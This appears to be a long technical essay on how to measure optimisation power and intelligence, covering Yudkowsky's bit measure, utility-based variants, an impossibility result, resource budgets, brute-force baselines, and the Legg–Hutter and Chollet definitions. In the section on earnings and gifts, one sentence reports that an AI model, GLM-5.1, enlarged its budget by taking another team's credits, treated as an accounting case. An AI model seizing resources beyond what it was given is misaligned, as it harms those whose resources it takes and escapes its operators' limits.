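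We can make a random guess equally unlikely to solve either problem. Let y be a number with 300 binary digits, and let the logical expression have 300 variables and exactly one solution. A correct answer to either problem then scores 300 bits, though a simple calculator program can do the subtraction at once. The commenter concluded that a definition is not very useful if it makes such a program as powerful as a machine that could solve every logical problem of this kind.

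The score can fail to reflect difficulty in other ways. A commenter on the 2023 post imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing them gives vastly different scores. A climber who reaches the top of a single smooth hill may score the same as one who finds the highest of a thousand peaks, if the two summits are equally small targets.

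Yudkowsky replied to the example of the hills by separating optimisation power from effort. Effort depends on the method of search, and a problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another, so he didn't want the definition to depend on a particular searcher. He also defines intelligence in *Measuring Optimization Power* as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits on a single task, and a subtraction program is useless in any other domain.

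This is a reasonable reply about intelligence, but the two tasks still get the same score. One remedy is to report a problem's difficulty separately. In *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter approach this through algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a program can be. Another remedy is to account for the resources an agent uses to reach its answer.

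### Using utilities instead of rankings

MacDermott and his co-author wanted a measure that depended on how much better one outcome is than another. They thought getting the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst.

Optimisation is hard to measure in terms of utility because a utility function has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change any of the agent's choices. Alex Altair ran into this problem in 2012 when he tried to measure optimisation by the rate at which expected utility rises, relative to its present level. By this measure, a rise from 10 to 20 is a gain of 100 per cent. If we add 90 to every utility, the same improvement becomes a rise from 100 to 110, a gain of only 10 per cent.

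*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome. It asks what share of the baseline's expected utility, above that minimum, comes from outcomes at least as good as x:

OP_u(x) = −log₂ [ sum of p(y) × (u(y) − u_min) over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ the same sum over all outcomes ]

Here p(y) is the baseline probability of y, u(y) is its utility, and u_min is the utility of the worst outcome. Changing the zero or the unit of the utility scale no longer changes the score. But the formula doesn't capture the intuition behind it, because the worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the second best of three outcomes always scores 0 bits, however good it is.

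MacDermott and his co-author rejected the formula for another reason. It depends too much on the worst outcome. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best scores −log₂(4/7), or 0.81 bits. Adding an imaginary outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening changes that score to 1.58 bits, although nothing about the agent or its prospects has changed. The post describes this as making the score arbitrarily low, but by this formula the score rises towards Yudkowsky's original one. An impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score in either direction. A commenter proposed measuring from the status quo instead, but if that means the baseline's expected utility, the gains and losses cancel out and the formula divides by zero.

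John Wentworth found a different link between utility and bits in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). An efficient code describes a state with probability q in −log₂ q bits, so likelier states have shorter descriptions. Suppose we assign each state a probability proportional to 2^u, where u is its utility. In the code for that distribution, better states have shorter descriptions, so an agent that maximises expected utility also minimises the expected length of a description of the world. In Wentworth's example, someone who turns a pile of lumber into a house makes the world easier to describe in a code that gives houses short descriptions.

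With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the invented probabilities are 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25, and the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Moving from the worst state to the best saves 4 bits, which equals the difference in utility. If we double all the utilities, the agent makes the same choices, but the move saves 8 bits. Wentworth himself notes that every choice of scale gives another valid code. MacDermott and his co-author conclude that the equivalence is exact but can't measure how much optimisation has taken place, because the extra bits are just extra units of utility.

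One commenter thought real agents might supply a scale, because they tend to choose better options more often without always choosing the best. An agent that is nearly indifferent to small improvements would then have a small scale. This approach would still need a method for estimating the scale from behaviour.

### Six conditions and an impossibility result

In August 2023, MacDermott and his co-author stopped proposing formulas and wrote down what they wanted from one. The score should depend on the baseline distribution, the distribution of outcomes that the agent's action brings about, and the utility function. They asked for six things:

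1. Small changes in any of these produce only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
4. The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility at its baseline level.
5. An action with higher expected utility always has a higher score.
6. If an agent picks between two actions at random, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by probability.

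They added an informal condition that the measure should be interesting and not weird. Above all, it should offer some insight that expected utility doesn't.

Yudkowsky's measure meets conditions 2, 3 and 6. It fails condition 4 because an idle agent scores above zero. It fails condition 5 because an action with lower expected utility can score more bits. For example, if three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely under the baseline, action B can score more bits than action A even though A has an expected utility of 3 and B has 2. The measure fails condition 1 because ties make scores jump. If the worst outcome's utility rises from 2.99 to 3, tying it with the second best, the second best's score drops from 0.58 bits to 0.

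The impossibility result is that any measure meeting all six conditions has the form

score = a × (expected utility with the action − expected utility under the baseline)

where a is a positive number that may depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on the action. The proof begins with condition 6, which implies that an action's score is the average of scores for its individual outcomes. Those outcome scores therefore work like a utility function. By condition 5, they rank every gamble in the same order as the agent's own utilities do. A standard theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern says that two utility functions with this property can differ only in their zero and unit. Condition 4 fixes the zero, so only the unit, a, is left to choose.

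So the first six conditions amount to expected utility on a new scale, which MacDermott and his co-author found uninteresting. They call this only moderately strong evidence against a better measure, since "interesting" has no exact meaning and some clever choice of *a* might be useful. A suggestion in the comments on their first post is perhaps more useful than they allow. It divides the gain in expected utility by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. This meets all six conditions as long as utility is uncertain under the baseline, and impossible outcomes can't affect it. However, it is measured in standard deviations rather than bits.

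One could also dispute the fourth and fifth conditions, which assume that optimisation power concerns how much an agent gains. Someone who thinks it concerns how difficult the result was to achieve has no reason to accept them, since a person who finds a banknote on the pavement may gain more than one who wins a small prize for a brilliant game of chess.

### Garrabrant's proposal

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up condition 6. He first measures an action's disturbance, which is how far it moves the probabilities of outcomes from the baseline, whether or not the agent likes the change. The amount of optimisation is then the least disturbance that could have produced an expected utility at least as high. An agent that causes a large disturbance for a small gain therefore scores low if a small disturbance could have achieved the same gain.

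To measure disturbance, the proposal uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another, p′:

D(p‖p′) = sum over outcomes x of p(x) × log₂(p(x)/p′(x))

Here p is the baseline distribution, and p′ is the distribution that minimises D while giving at least as much expected utility as the action does. For action A, which guarantees a utility of 3, p′ gives the worst, middle and best outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Its divergence from the baseline is about 0.14 bits, which is A's score.

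If an action lowers expected utility, MacDermott and his co-author give it a negative score whose size is the least disturbance needed to return to where the agent started. They show that the combined measure meets the first five conditions. The table compares it with the other measures for A and B, using utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and an even baseline.

| Measure | A: second best for certain | B: best or worst, with equal chances |
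|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's expected bits | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| Garrabrant's measure, in bits | 0.14 | −0.02 |

The divergence depends on which distribution comes first. In the published order, a robot that tidies the room 90 per cent of the time scores 3.3 bits, but a perfect robot scores infinity, and would do so even if the room had a 50 per cent chance of being tidy anyway. If we swap the two distributions, the perfect robot scores 11 bits with the original odds, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure, which seems more sensible.

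Giving up condition 6 also means we can no longer score each outcome separately and take the average. How serious this loss is depends on how closely we want the theory to resemble information theory, where the entropy of a message source is the average information in its messages. MacDermott and his co-author left open how to score a series of actions. They thought it natural for the scores of independent events to add up, as information does, but had not worked out how to state this formally.

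### Later work

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and several colleagues went on to the related question of how far behaviour is directed at a goal, which is different from how improbable its results are. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, applies to causal models and Markov decision processes, and it can use a known utility function or a class of candidate functions.

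*some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) points out that a ranking of states doesn't specify when to assess the state. For example, a room that is tidy at noon may be a mess by six. If a task has a last step, we can score the state at that point, but if the task never ends, we need a way to combine the rankings of all the states along the way.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats optimising power as an input to a model instead of a quantity to measure. An optimiser takes an initial distribution over states, a value function and a number k, and returns a new distribution. When k is 0, the distribution stays the same, and as k rises, probability becomes more concentrated on high-value states. The definition is deliberately general because there is more than one way to concentrate probability.

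For that reason, k need not be a number of bits. An optimiser that picks at random from the best 1/2^k of the initial distribution does score at least k bits on Yudkowsky's measure. But another optimiser might multiply each state's probability by 2^(k × value) and then rescale the results to add up to 1. Its score for a given k would depend on the units of value, the same difficulty as with Wentworth's codes.

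## Measuring optimisation power from a fixed starting budget

Exhaustive search, which tries every option, requires no skill, but with enough time it finds the best outcome in any problem with finitely many options. It therefore gets the highest possible score on the bit measure. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* saw little point in a measure that gives such a stupid algorithm full marks. Another participant replied that the measure scores what an agent actually achieves. An AI that will be destroyed in a year unless it produces something can't finish an exhaustive search of a very large problem in that time, so it will score zero.

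The reply works only because it adds a deadline, which Yudkowsky's definition doesn't mention. The critic pointed out that exhaustive search would score differently after ten minutes than after ten years, so the algorithm has no single score. The defender accepted this for an algorithm in the abstract, but thought the measure made sense for a particular system, meaning an agent with its code, hardware and the power available to it.

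### Effective optimisation power

Effective optimisation power puts these conditions into the definition. It is the number of bits an agent achieves on average, and it depends on five things:

EOP(agent, goal, environment, endowment, deadline)

The formula in the previous section gives the optimisation power in bits. The baseline distribution describes the same environment with the agent removed and its endowment left unused until the deadline.

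The environment has to be on the list because it can matter more than the agent. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that it is easy to get a taco in Berkeley and hard to get one in a desert, and found it odd that a person's optimisation power should change so much with the surroundings. This is less odd if we treat the score as a measure of the person in those surroundings. The environment also includes other agents, so a program that does very well alone may achieve almost nothing against competent opponents.

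The endowment is on the list for a similar reason. When Yudkowsky first proposed counting bits, a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked what distinguished the idea from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. Very little distinguishes them if we leave out the endowment. An heir with no talent can commission a cathedral just as improbable as one that a penniless genius somehow got built.

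### Dividing by the resources used

In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used, so that natural selection, with its vast resources, would not outrank human engineers. Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources made little sense.

We can check this with brute-force search, which tries options at random and keeps the best. If the goal ranks a very large number of options without ties, the best of n random tries typically ranks in about the top 1/n of options, so it scores about log₂(n) bits. (The average is about 0.8 bits higher when n is large.) Doubling the number of tries therefore adds about one bit. A thousand tries give about 10 bits, and a million give about 20. The ten-year search, about 526,000 times as long as the ten-minute one, gets about 19 bits more.

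Dividing the bits of optimisation by the number of tries gives the shorter search 10/1,000, or 0.01 bits per try, and the longer one 20/1,000,000, or 0.00002. By this measure, the shorter search is 500 times more intelligent, although both searches use the same program. A single random guess averages 1.4 bits, so the program would score highest if it stopped after one guess.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that dividing bits of optimisation by computing operations was "a very naive method". He imagined one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion, with the same task and goal. Division rates them equally, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. Brute-force search supports his view, since doubling the number of operations would gain an unskilled searcher only one more bit, while the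 second mind got 40 more than the first.

A commenter on the same post made a more basic objection. Suppose an agent's ranking of outcomes covers everything it cares about. Any resources it has left at the end already affect how good the outcome is, because the agent could use them for something else it wants. Dividing by resources therefore counts them twice. Efficiency matters for an intermediate goal, such as using little machine time on one proof so that more is left for the next.

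Ratios do work when the systems produce the same output. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) divides a system's power consumption by its score on a weighted set of tasks. One example is a single neural network run on an ordinary processor, a graphics processor and a chip modelled on the brain. The network does the same job each time, so the hardware with the lowest ratio wastes the least energy. The ratio is less helpful when the scores differ. For example, a 10-watt system that scores 0.5 uses 20 watts per unit of score, while a 100-watt system that scores 0.9 uses 111. Although the first has the lower ratio, ten of them might still fail every task that only the second can do.

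### Bits beyond brute force

Subtraction avoids the worst of these problems. We work out how many bits brute-force search would get from the same endowment by the same deadline, and subtract them from the agent's score:

bits beyond brute force = EOP − log₂(number of tries the endowment could pay for)

An agent that gets 30 bits from a million tries is about 10 bits beyond brute force. An unskilled searcher would need about a billion tries to match it, which is a thousand times the budget. Each bit beyond brute force is therefore equivalent to doubling the starting budget. The thousand-try and million-try brute-force searches both score about zero, as they should.

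Suppose that testing one option in Yudkowsky's example takes one operation. A trillion random tries would give about 40 bits, so the first mind is no better than brute force, while the second is 39 bits beyond it. Testing an option would really take many operations. If it took a million, brute force would get only 20 bits from the first budget and 21 from the second, so the two minds would be 20 and 59 bits beyond it. The gap between the minds is still 39 bits. An error in the assumed number of operations per try changes every score on a task by the same amount, so we can compare agents without knowing that number accurately.

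With 10⁴⁴ experiments, brute force would get about 146 bits. Natural selection has presumably done far better, because it keeps what worked and builds on it. It can still fall well short of what engineers could do with as many experiments, which would put it roughly where Yudkowsky wanted to place it, between brute force and engineers.

Brute force can be hard to beat. *Bayes Optimal Early Stopping Policies* (2019) cites earlier work in which random search, combined with a simple rule for allocating resources, often outperformed sophisticated optimisation algorithms. The paper studies problems like training many versions of a machine-learning model, where a searcher can track each version's accuracy during training and abandon it early. If a searcher could reject nearly all bad options after a tenth of the usual test, it could try almost ten times as many, which is worth about 3.3 bits. So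 a published number of bits beyond brute force doesn't mean much unless we know whether the brute-force searcher could also end tests early.

The logarithm also depends on the goal. In the logic problem with 300 variables and exactly one solution, all wrong answers are equally bad. A million random guesses will almost certainly all be wrong, so brute force scores almost nothing instead of 20 bits. For such problems, we have to work out brute force's actual score and subtract it.

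A large budget can also hide skill. Suppose a problem has about a million options, so nobody can score more than 20 bits. A perfect agent beats brute force by about 10 bits when both have a thousand tries, but by almost nothing when both have a million, even though the agent is equally good in both cases.

### Production functions

Hanson suggested replacing the single number with a production function, which economists use to describe how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. If we vary only the endowment, we get a performance curve. The invented figures below are the bits of optimisation power that two agents and a brute-force searcher each get from three budgets.

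| Tries allowed | Brute force | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 25 | 12 |
| 1 million | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 35 | 48 |

In a test with a million tries, agents C and D would score the same, each 10 bits beyond brute force. The other rows show that C starts with good guesses but gains little from searching further, while D starts not much better than chance but makes excellent use of a large budget.

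Both agents beat brute force at every budget in the table, so both rank above it. Which of them ranks higher depends on the budget. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have to settle for this kind of partial ordering, in which only some pairs of minds have a definite order.

Hanson also wanted to look at how quickly output rises as an input increases. Yudkowsky asked whether this was less naive, since it divides the extra output by the extra resource. His doubt was justified, because one more random try adds about 0.0014 bits on average near a thousand tries but only about 0.0000014 near a million, so the same program again looks a thousand times worse with the larger budget. Measuring the gain per doubling of the budget avoids this problem. Brute force gains one bit per doubling at every budget, while C gains about half a bit and D about 1.8. At these rates, brute force would catch up with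 C at around a trillion tries, unless C detected that its method was no longer effective and switched to guessing.

A performance curve doesn't have to rise as resources increase. One commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* wondered whether a human mind with ten times the memory would work better or be overwhelmed, and whether it could run at all on half its present resources. The commenter also noticed that Yudkowsky's example doesn't include how each mind would perform with the other's budget. We therefore know only one point on each curve and have to guess the rest.

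Curves also help with the puzzle about subtraction and logic, where a correct answer to either problem scores 300 bits. The calculator program reaches that score with very little computing, while a program for the logic problem may take hours or never finish, so their curves rise at very different points.

Drawing a curve requires many runs from different endowments. This is feasible for software, since we can start identical copies of a program with different budgets, but nobody can rerun natural selection with half the time. Even for software, high scores are hard to check by random sampling. If a result scores 30 bits, we would expect to draw about a billion samples before finding one as good, and for 80 bits about 10²⁴. Yudkowsky admits that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for real-world problems, and regards the measure as an ideal that practical methods can approximate.

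### Earnings and gifts

So far the budget has been fixed, but agents can enlarge it. Resources that an agent acquires for itself during the period should count as part of its achievement, while resources that others give it should count as part of its starting budget, even if they arrive after the start.

Suppose three programs each have a year to find the strongest design for a bridge. Each starts with one machine, which can test a million designs a month, and none has any skill at choosing designs. The first program searches all year. The second sells its machine time for three months, buys seven more machines with the proceeds, and then searches on all eight. The third searches from the start, and after three months a donor gives it seven more machines.

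| Program | Designs tested | Bits | Bits per machine-month used | Bits beyond brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches all year | 12 million | 23.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Trades, then searches | 72 million | 26.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| Receives a gift | 75 million | 26.2 | 0.35 | 0 |

The last column follows the accounting rule. For the second program, brute force gets only the one machine the program started with. The 2.6 bits measure the program's skill at trading, which is its only skill. For the third program, brute force also gets the donated machines, so the gift doesn't raise the program's score.

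When we divide by everything each program used, the second program gets less than a fifth of the first's rating, even though it found a better bridge from the same start. Any agent that acquires resources successfully will tend to be underrated in this way, because its acquisitions increase the divisor. Dividing by the endowment alone would at least put these two programs in the right order.

Some cases fall between earnings and gifts. Investors may give a company money because its plans impressed them, or because they fund every company in the field. To separate the two, we can estimate what an unskilled agent in the same position would have received. If it would have got three of the seven machines, those three count as endowment and the other four as achievement. This estimate involves some guesswork, as does choosing a baseline distribution.

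This rule counts theft as an achievement. GLM-5.1 enlarged its budget by taking another team's credits, and a measure of how well an agent achieves its goals has to include that, whether or not the agent should have taken them.

The result depends on when the period begins. If it begins in the fourth month, the second program's eight machines count as its starting budget, and its lead over brute force falls from 2.6 bits to zero. To credit an agent for how it built up its resources, we have to start measuring before it had them.

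### Resource holdings as a yardstick

Measuring an agent's optimisation power in bits requires knowing what the agent wants. It is fairly easy to compare two bridge designers this way, but much less clear how to compare a bridge designer with a poet. Yudkowsky wanted a definition that would work for different goals and let us recognise intelligence by observation, without assuming the goals in advance.

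Instrumental convergence gives most agents some reason to acquire resources, so we could compare two agents' optimisation power by giving them equal endowments and seeing which holds more at the end, without having to know what either wanted the resources for. This would work tolerably well for agents still in an early stage of expansion, like A and B in the earlier growth example, because they invest nearly everything whatever their final goals are.

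An agent's final resources stop being a good measure of its optimisation power once it spends some of them on its goal. A paperclip maker that has turned all its steel into paperclips has succeeded by its own standard, but has no steel left. Adding back what the agent spent only partly corrects for this. Suppose two equally skilled agents start with 100 units and earn 10 per cent a period. One saves everything and has 259 units after ten periods. The other spends 5 units at the end of each period and has 180. Adding back the 50 units it spent gives 230, which is still less than 259 because those units would have earned returns too. Comparing the agents' rates of return on what they invested is better, since both earn 10 per cent. But if returns diminish with scale, even this comparison is fair only between agents of similar size.

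Goals also differ in how many resources they require. Measured by holdings, an agent that stops at 400 units because it has nearly everything it wants will look weaker than an equally skilled agent that wants more. Holdings then depend more on how much each agent wants than on how skilled it is.

Comparing agents that hold different resources also requires a common unit of value. Suppose one agent ends with 10 units of processing power and 2 of memory, and another ends with 4 of processing power and 6 of memory. If a unit of each resource is worth the same, the first agent is ahead 12 to 10. If a unit of memory is worth twice as much as a unit of processing power, the second is ahead 16 to 14.

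Economists would normally use market prices to value the starting resources. Yudkowsky replies that this leaves the valuation to hedge funds, and that a society with stupid hedge funds will have stupid valuations. Market prices are a reasonable choice for comparing two firms that trade in the same market. But we can't use them to measure how intelligent the whole economy is, because the economy sets them, and a more capable system might value the same resources quite differently.

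One could instead measure what each resource is worth to the agent. Under a principle of resource balance that Yudkowsky credits to Omohundro, a well-designed agent would already have moved a unit of computing power from one task to another if doing so could increase its expected utility. A marginal unit must therefore be worth the same in every task, and expected utility works like a currency within the agent. But an observer can't safely infer what resources are worth from an agent's behaviour. If the agent would rather have two units of processing power than one of memory, memory may be less than twice as useful, or the agent may be bad at using memory. We could tell which only if we already knew how well designed the agent was.

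Information is especially hard to count as a resource, because a second copy of a file adds almost no value. Yudkowsky asks how to count the resources used in an essay that draws on a thousand unique memories. None of the memories can replace another, and the writer still has them all afterwards. A measure based on the resources held will therefore suit a mining company better than a research institute.

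The last difficulty is that an agent can multiply its resources by luck. If 1,024 agents each bet everything they have on a fair coin, double or nothing, ten times in a row, then on average one ends with 1,024 times what it started with and the rest end with nothing. Someone who saw only the winner would think it extraordinarily capable. Repeating the experiment would soon correct this mistake, but we can usually observe only one run of history, and we are more likely to hear about the winners.

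### Where the agent ends

This accounting assumes that we know what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its surroundings. The usual mathematical model, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes, makes this easy. The agent repeatedly sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. Each action may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent has a perfect memory that uses none of its resources.

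Our conclusion about an agent's optimisation power depends on whether we count its stored memories as part of the agent or as part of its starting resources. Suppose a language model scores 12 bits on a task by itself and 20 bits with a file of notes from earlier work. If the notes are part of the agent, its score is 20 bits. If they are part of its starting resources, we should compare it with other agents that have the same notes, some of which might do just as well.

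One workable rule is to count something as endowment if we could give it to a rival and still have two different agents to compare. Notes, calculators and search engines count under this rule. A language model's trained parameters don't, because a rival that received them in place of its own would become a copy of the first agent. The rule makes comparisons consistent, but it doesn't find a natural boundary between agent and endowment, and there may not be one.

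Hardware passes the test too, since two programs can take turns on the same machine. Perrier instead scores the algorithm and its hardware together, because he wants to know which combination uses the least energy. Someone who wants to know which program is better designed should run both on identical machines.

Hired help is harder to classify. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence, since you can buy a phone instead of inventing one. If a theorem prover pays a mathematician to find a key lemma, the wages come out of its endowment, and mathematicians for hire are part of the environment. Its skill is in knowing whom to hire and what to ask. This seems fair, but it makes the result depend heavily on the environment. The same program with the same money would achieve much less in a world without mathematicians, just as most human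 employers would achieve much less without people to hire. If the mathematician helps for free, the help counts as a gift, unless the program had to do something clever to get it.

The same question arises about the programmers' earlier work. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, whereas the machine had to search afresh in every game. If we measure only the machine, the programmers' years of effort are left out of the budget and appear as the machine's skill, but if we measure the machine and its programmers together, the budget includes those years. The first measure is right for predicting the next game, and the second for judging how cleverly the whole project used its time.

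### Information as an input

An agent's initial knowledge also affects its score, even though information isn't a resource by the opportunity-cost test, so we should state that knowledge alongside the endowment. It would be useful to know how much one extra bit of information can change the score.

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd answer a closely related question about entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a system's state. They compare a controller that acts blindly with one that first observes the system. Each bit the observing controller gathers lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than blind control could.

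A lamp with unknown wiring is the simplest case. Half of all such lamps come on when the switch is up, and half when it is down. A blind controller leaves the lamp equally likely to be on or off, whichever way it sets the switch. A controller that looks at the wiring first can make sure the lamp is on. Its one bit of observation removes one bit of entropy, which is exactly the limit.

The gain in optimisation power can be far larger. Suppose a locked panel controls 1,000 switches in random positions, and an agent wants one particular pattern. The panel has a 20-bit code, and the agent gets one attempt to enter it. If the agent has to guess, it has about a one in a million chance of success and averages about 0.001 bits of optimisation. If it knows the code, it achieves all 1,000 bits. The 20 bits of information therefore add almost 1,000 bits of optimisation, or about 50 for each bit observed.

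This doesn't contradict the theorem. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a fuller treatment of the same result, makes clear that the comparison gives the blind controller the most favourable starting conditions possible. These include a panel whose code is always the same, which a controller could open without looking. Blind control can then remove 1,000 bits of entropy, and the theorem allows another 20. The theorem holds for the locked panel but gives little information about how much the code would help an agent that doesn't have it.

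Knowing k random bits can multiply an agent's average optimisation power by at most 2^k. An agent that lacks the bits can guess them and be right with probability 1/2^k. Since scores are never negative, guessing earns at least 1/2^k of the average score the agent would get if it knew the bits. One bit can therefore at most double the score, as it does with the lamp, where a blind controller averages half a bit and one that has seen the wiring gets a full bit. The panel also reaches the limit, since 20 bits multiply the score by 2²⁰, or about a million.

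How much the code is worth also depends on the agent's starting resources. An agent that can make a million attempts at the panel will probably find the code by brute force, so telling it the code saves at most those attempts. If the panel locks for good after three wrong guesses, no number of extra machines or planned attempts can make up for not knowing the code.

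## What starting resources do to comparisons of intelligence

An agent that knows the code to a locked panel will beat a far better designed agent that has to guess it. "A is more intelligent than B" is therefore incomplete, much like "A is further away than B" without a point to measure from. To complete it, we have to state what each agent starts with, how long it has and which tasks count. Effective optimisation power already depends on all three, with each task defined as a goal in an environment.

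### When the ranking depends on the budget

In the previous section, the performance curves of agents C and D cross. The table below adds agent E, whose figures are also invented, and gives each agent's score in bits.

| Tries allowed | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 12 | 27 |
| 1 million | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| 1 billion | 35 | 48 | 50 |

We can't rank C and D without naming a budget, but E beats both at all three budgets. If E's curve is also above theirs at every other budget, we can say E is better at this task without naming one.

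That is a demanding condition, and three tests don't establish it. Between a million tries and a billion, D gains 18 bits and E gains 17. If both continue at those rates, D will catch up with E at 10¹⁵ tries. In practice, we can usually claim only that one agent is ahead over the range of budgets tested.

Deadlines can reverse a ranking too. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, give an example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). One agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and from then on earns 1.0 in every cycle. These are their total rewards:

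| Cycles | Quick agent | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 36 |
| 640 | 576 | 576 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 936 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,936 |

Anyone who stops the test before cycle 640 will prefer the quick agent. Legg and Hutter conclude that which agent is better depends on how we value early reward relative to late reward.

One agent is rarely better than another at every task. A pocket calculator does long division faster than any mathematician, but we still call the mathematician more intelligent because long division is a tiny part of what we care about. To measure general intelligence with a single number, we have to decide how much each task counts.

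### What the best-known definitions hold fixed

Legg and Hutter did want a single number. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They used the usual model of actions, observations and rewards, and allowed any environment that a computer could simulate. Universal intelligence adds up the agent's expected rewards over all such environments:

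Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that follow Occam's razor by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

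The formula avoids the need to pick a deadline by including only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment has its own balance between early and late reward, so some favour the quick agent and others the explorer. Averaging over them always produces a ranking, but which agent has more reward still depends on when you compare them.

The weights depend on the reference machine, the computer for which we write the programs. Suppose there were only two environments. Agent A earns 0.6 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.5 in both. If the first environment takes 10 bits to describe and the second takes 12, the first gets four times as much weight, and A scores 2.6 to B's 2.5. On another machine, both environments might take 11 bits, and B would score 1.0 to A's 0.8. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change agents'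 relative intelligence, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference machines.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Someone who takes this view needs another way to weight the environments, or has to accept that some pairs of agents have no definite order of intelligence.

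Outside resources don't make comparisons by universal intelligence unfair, because any money or machines in an environment are available to every agent that enters it. But the measure doesn't count how much computation an agent uses to think. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment before each move, and no computer could run it.

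Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing costs out of their definition of intelligence. They consider including resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If a new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to say that the resulting, enormously powerful machines were not intelligent. They add that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

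The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but it doesn't show that we can leave the budget unstated. Legg and Hutter's agent is a complete rule for choosing actions, so the same program counts as two different agents if it runs out of time on a slow computer but finishes on a fast one. So their measure, like Perrier's ratio, ranks each program together with its hardware, and we can't use it to tell which program is better designed.

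Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a test that people can run. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language, used each one as an environment, and averaged the rewards that an agent earned. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, came first in episodes of 100,000 cycles. In shorter episodes it lost its place while the other agents kept their order, apparently because its complex model of the environment takes a long time to learn. They tried to modify MC-AIXI to do as well in short episodes, but failed. Its change in rank with episode length is a measured case of the crossing in Legg and Hutter's example.

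MC-AIXI's score also rose consistently when Legg and Veness let it simulate more possible futures before each move, so it has no single score unless the amount of computing is fixed. It already used far more computing than its rivals, which may partly explain why it came first. Scores also depend on the range of tasks. Legg and Veness describe an experiment by other researchers in which people did no better than a simple learning program in small, randomly connected environments. They suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than humans.

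François Chollet, who created the ARC series of tests, charges agents for what they know. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the total is an average over a chosen set of tasks, weighted by how much we value each. Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the training examples nor the system's initial state supplies.

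Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a game. System G starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.4, while system H starts with priors of 0.6 and needs experience of 0.1. On experience alone, H ranks first because it needed a quarter as much as G. Chollet's measure divides by the sum of priors and experience, which is 0.5 for G and 0.7 for H, so G scores 40 per cent higher if generalisation difficulty is the same for both. Generalisation difficulty would probably be lower for H because of its head start, which would widen the gap.

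Chollet's measure is a ratio, but it avoids the worst problem with dividing bits by resources because it compares systems at a fixed level of skill that all of them can reach. He thinks comparing the efficiency of systems means little if they end up with vastly different skills. A drawback of the threshold is that a system that just misses it gets no credit for that task.

Chollet's formula leaves out computing, time, energy and risk, though he lists all four as possible additions. It could therefore rank a system that learns a game from ten examples and a month of computing in a data centre above one that needs twenty examples and a minute on a laptop. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), an essay written as a dialogue, doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

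| Definition | Tasks | Deadline | Computing | Knowledge at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | All computable environments, simple ones weighted most | Differs by environment | Free | Free |
| Legg and Veness's test | Random sample of programs | Length of the episode | Free | Free |
| Chollet's definition | Chosen set, with a skill threshold | None | Free | Counted as a cost |

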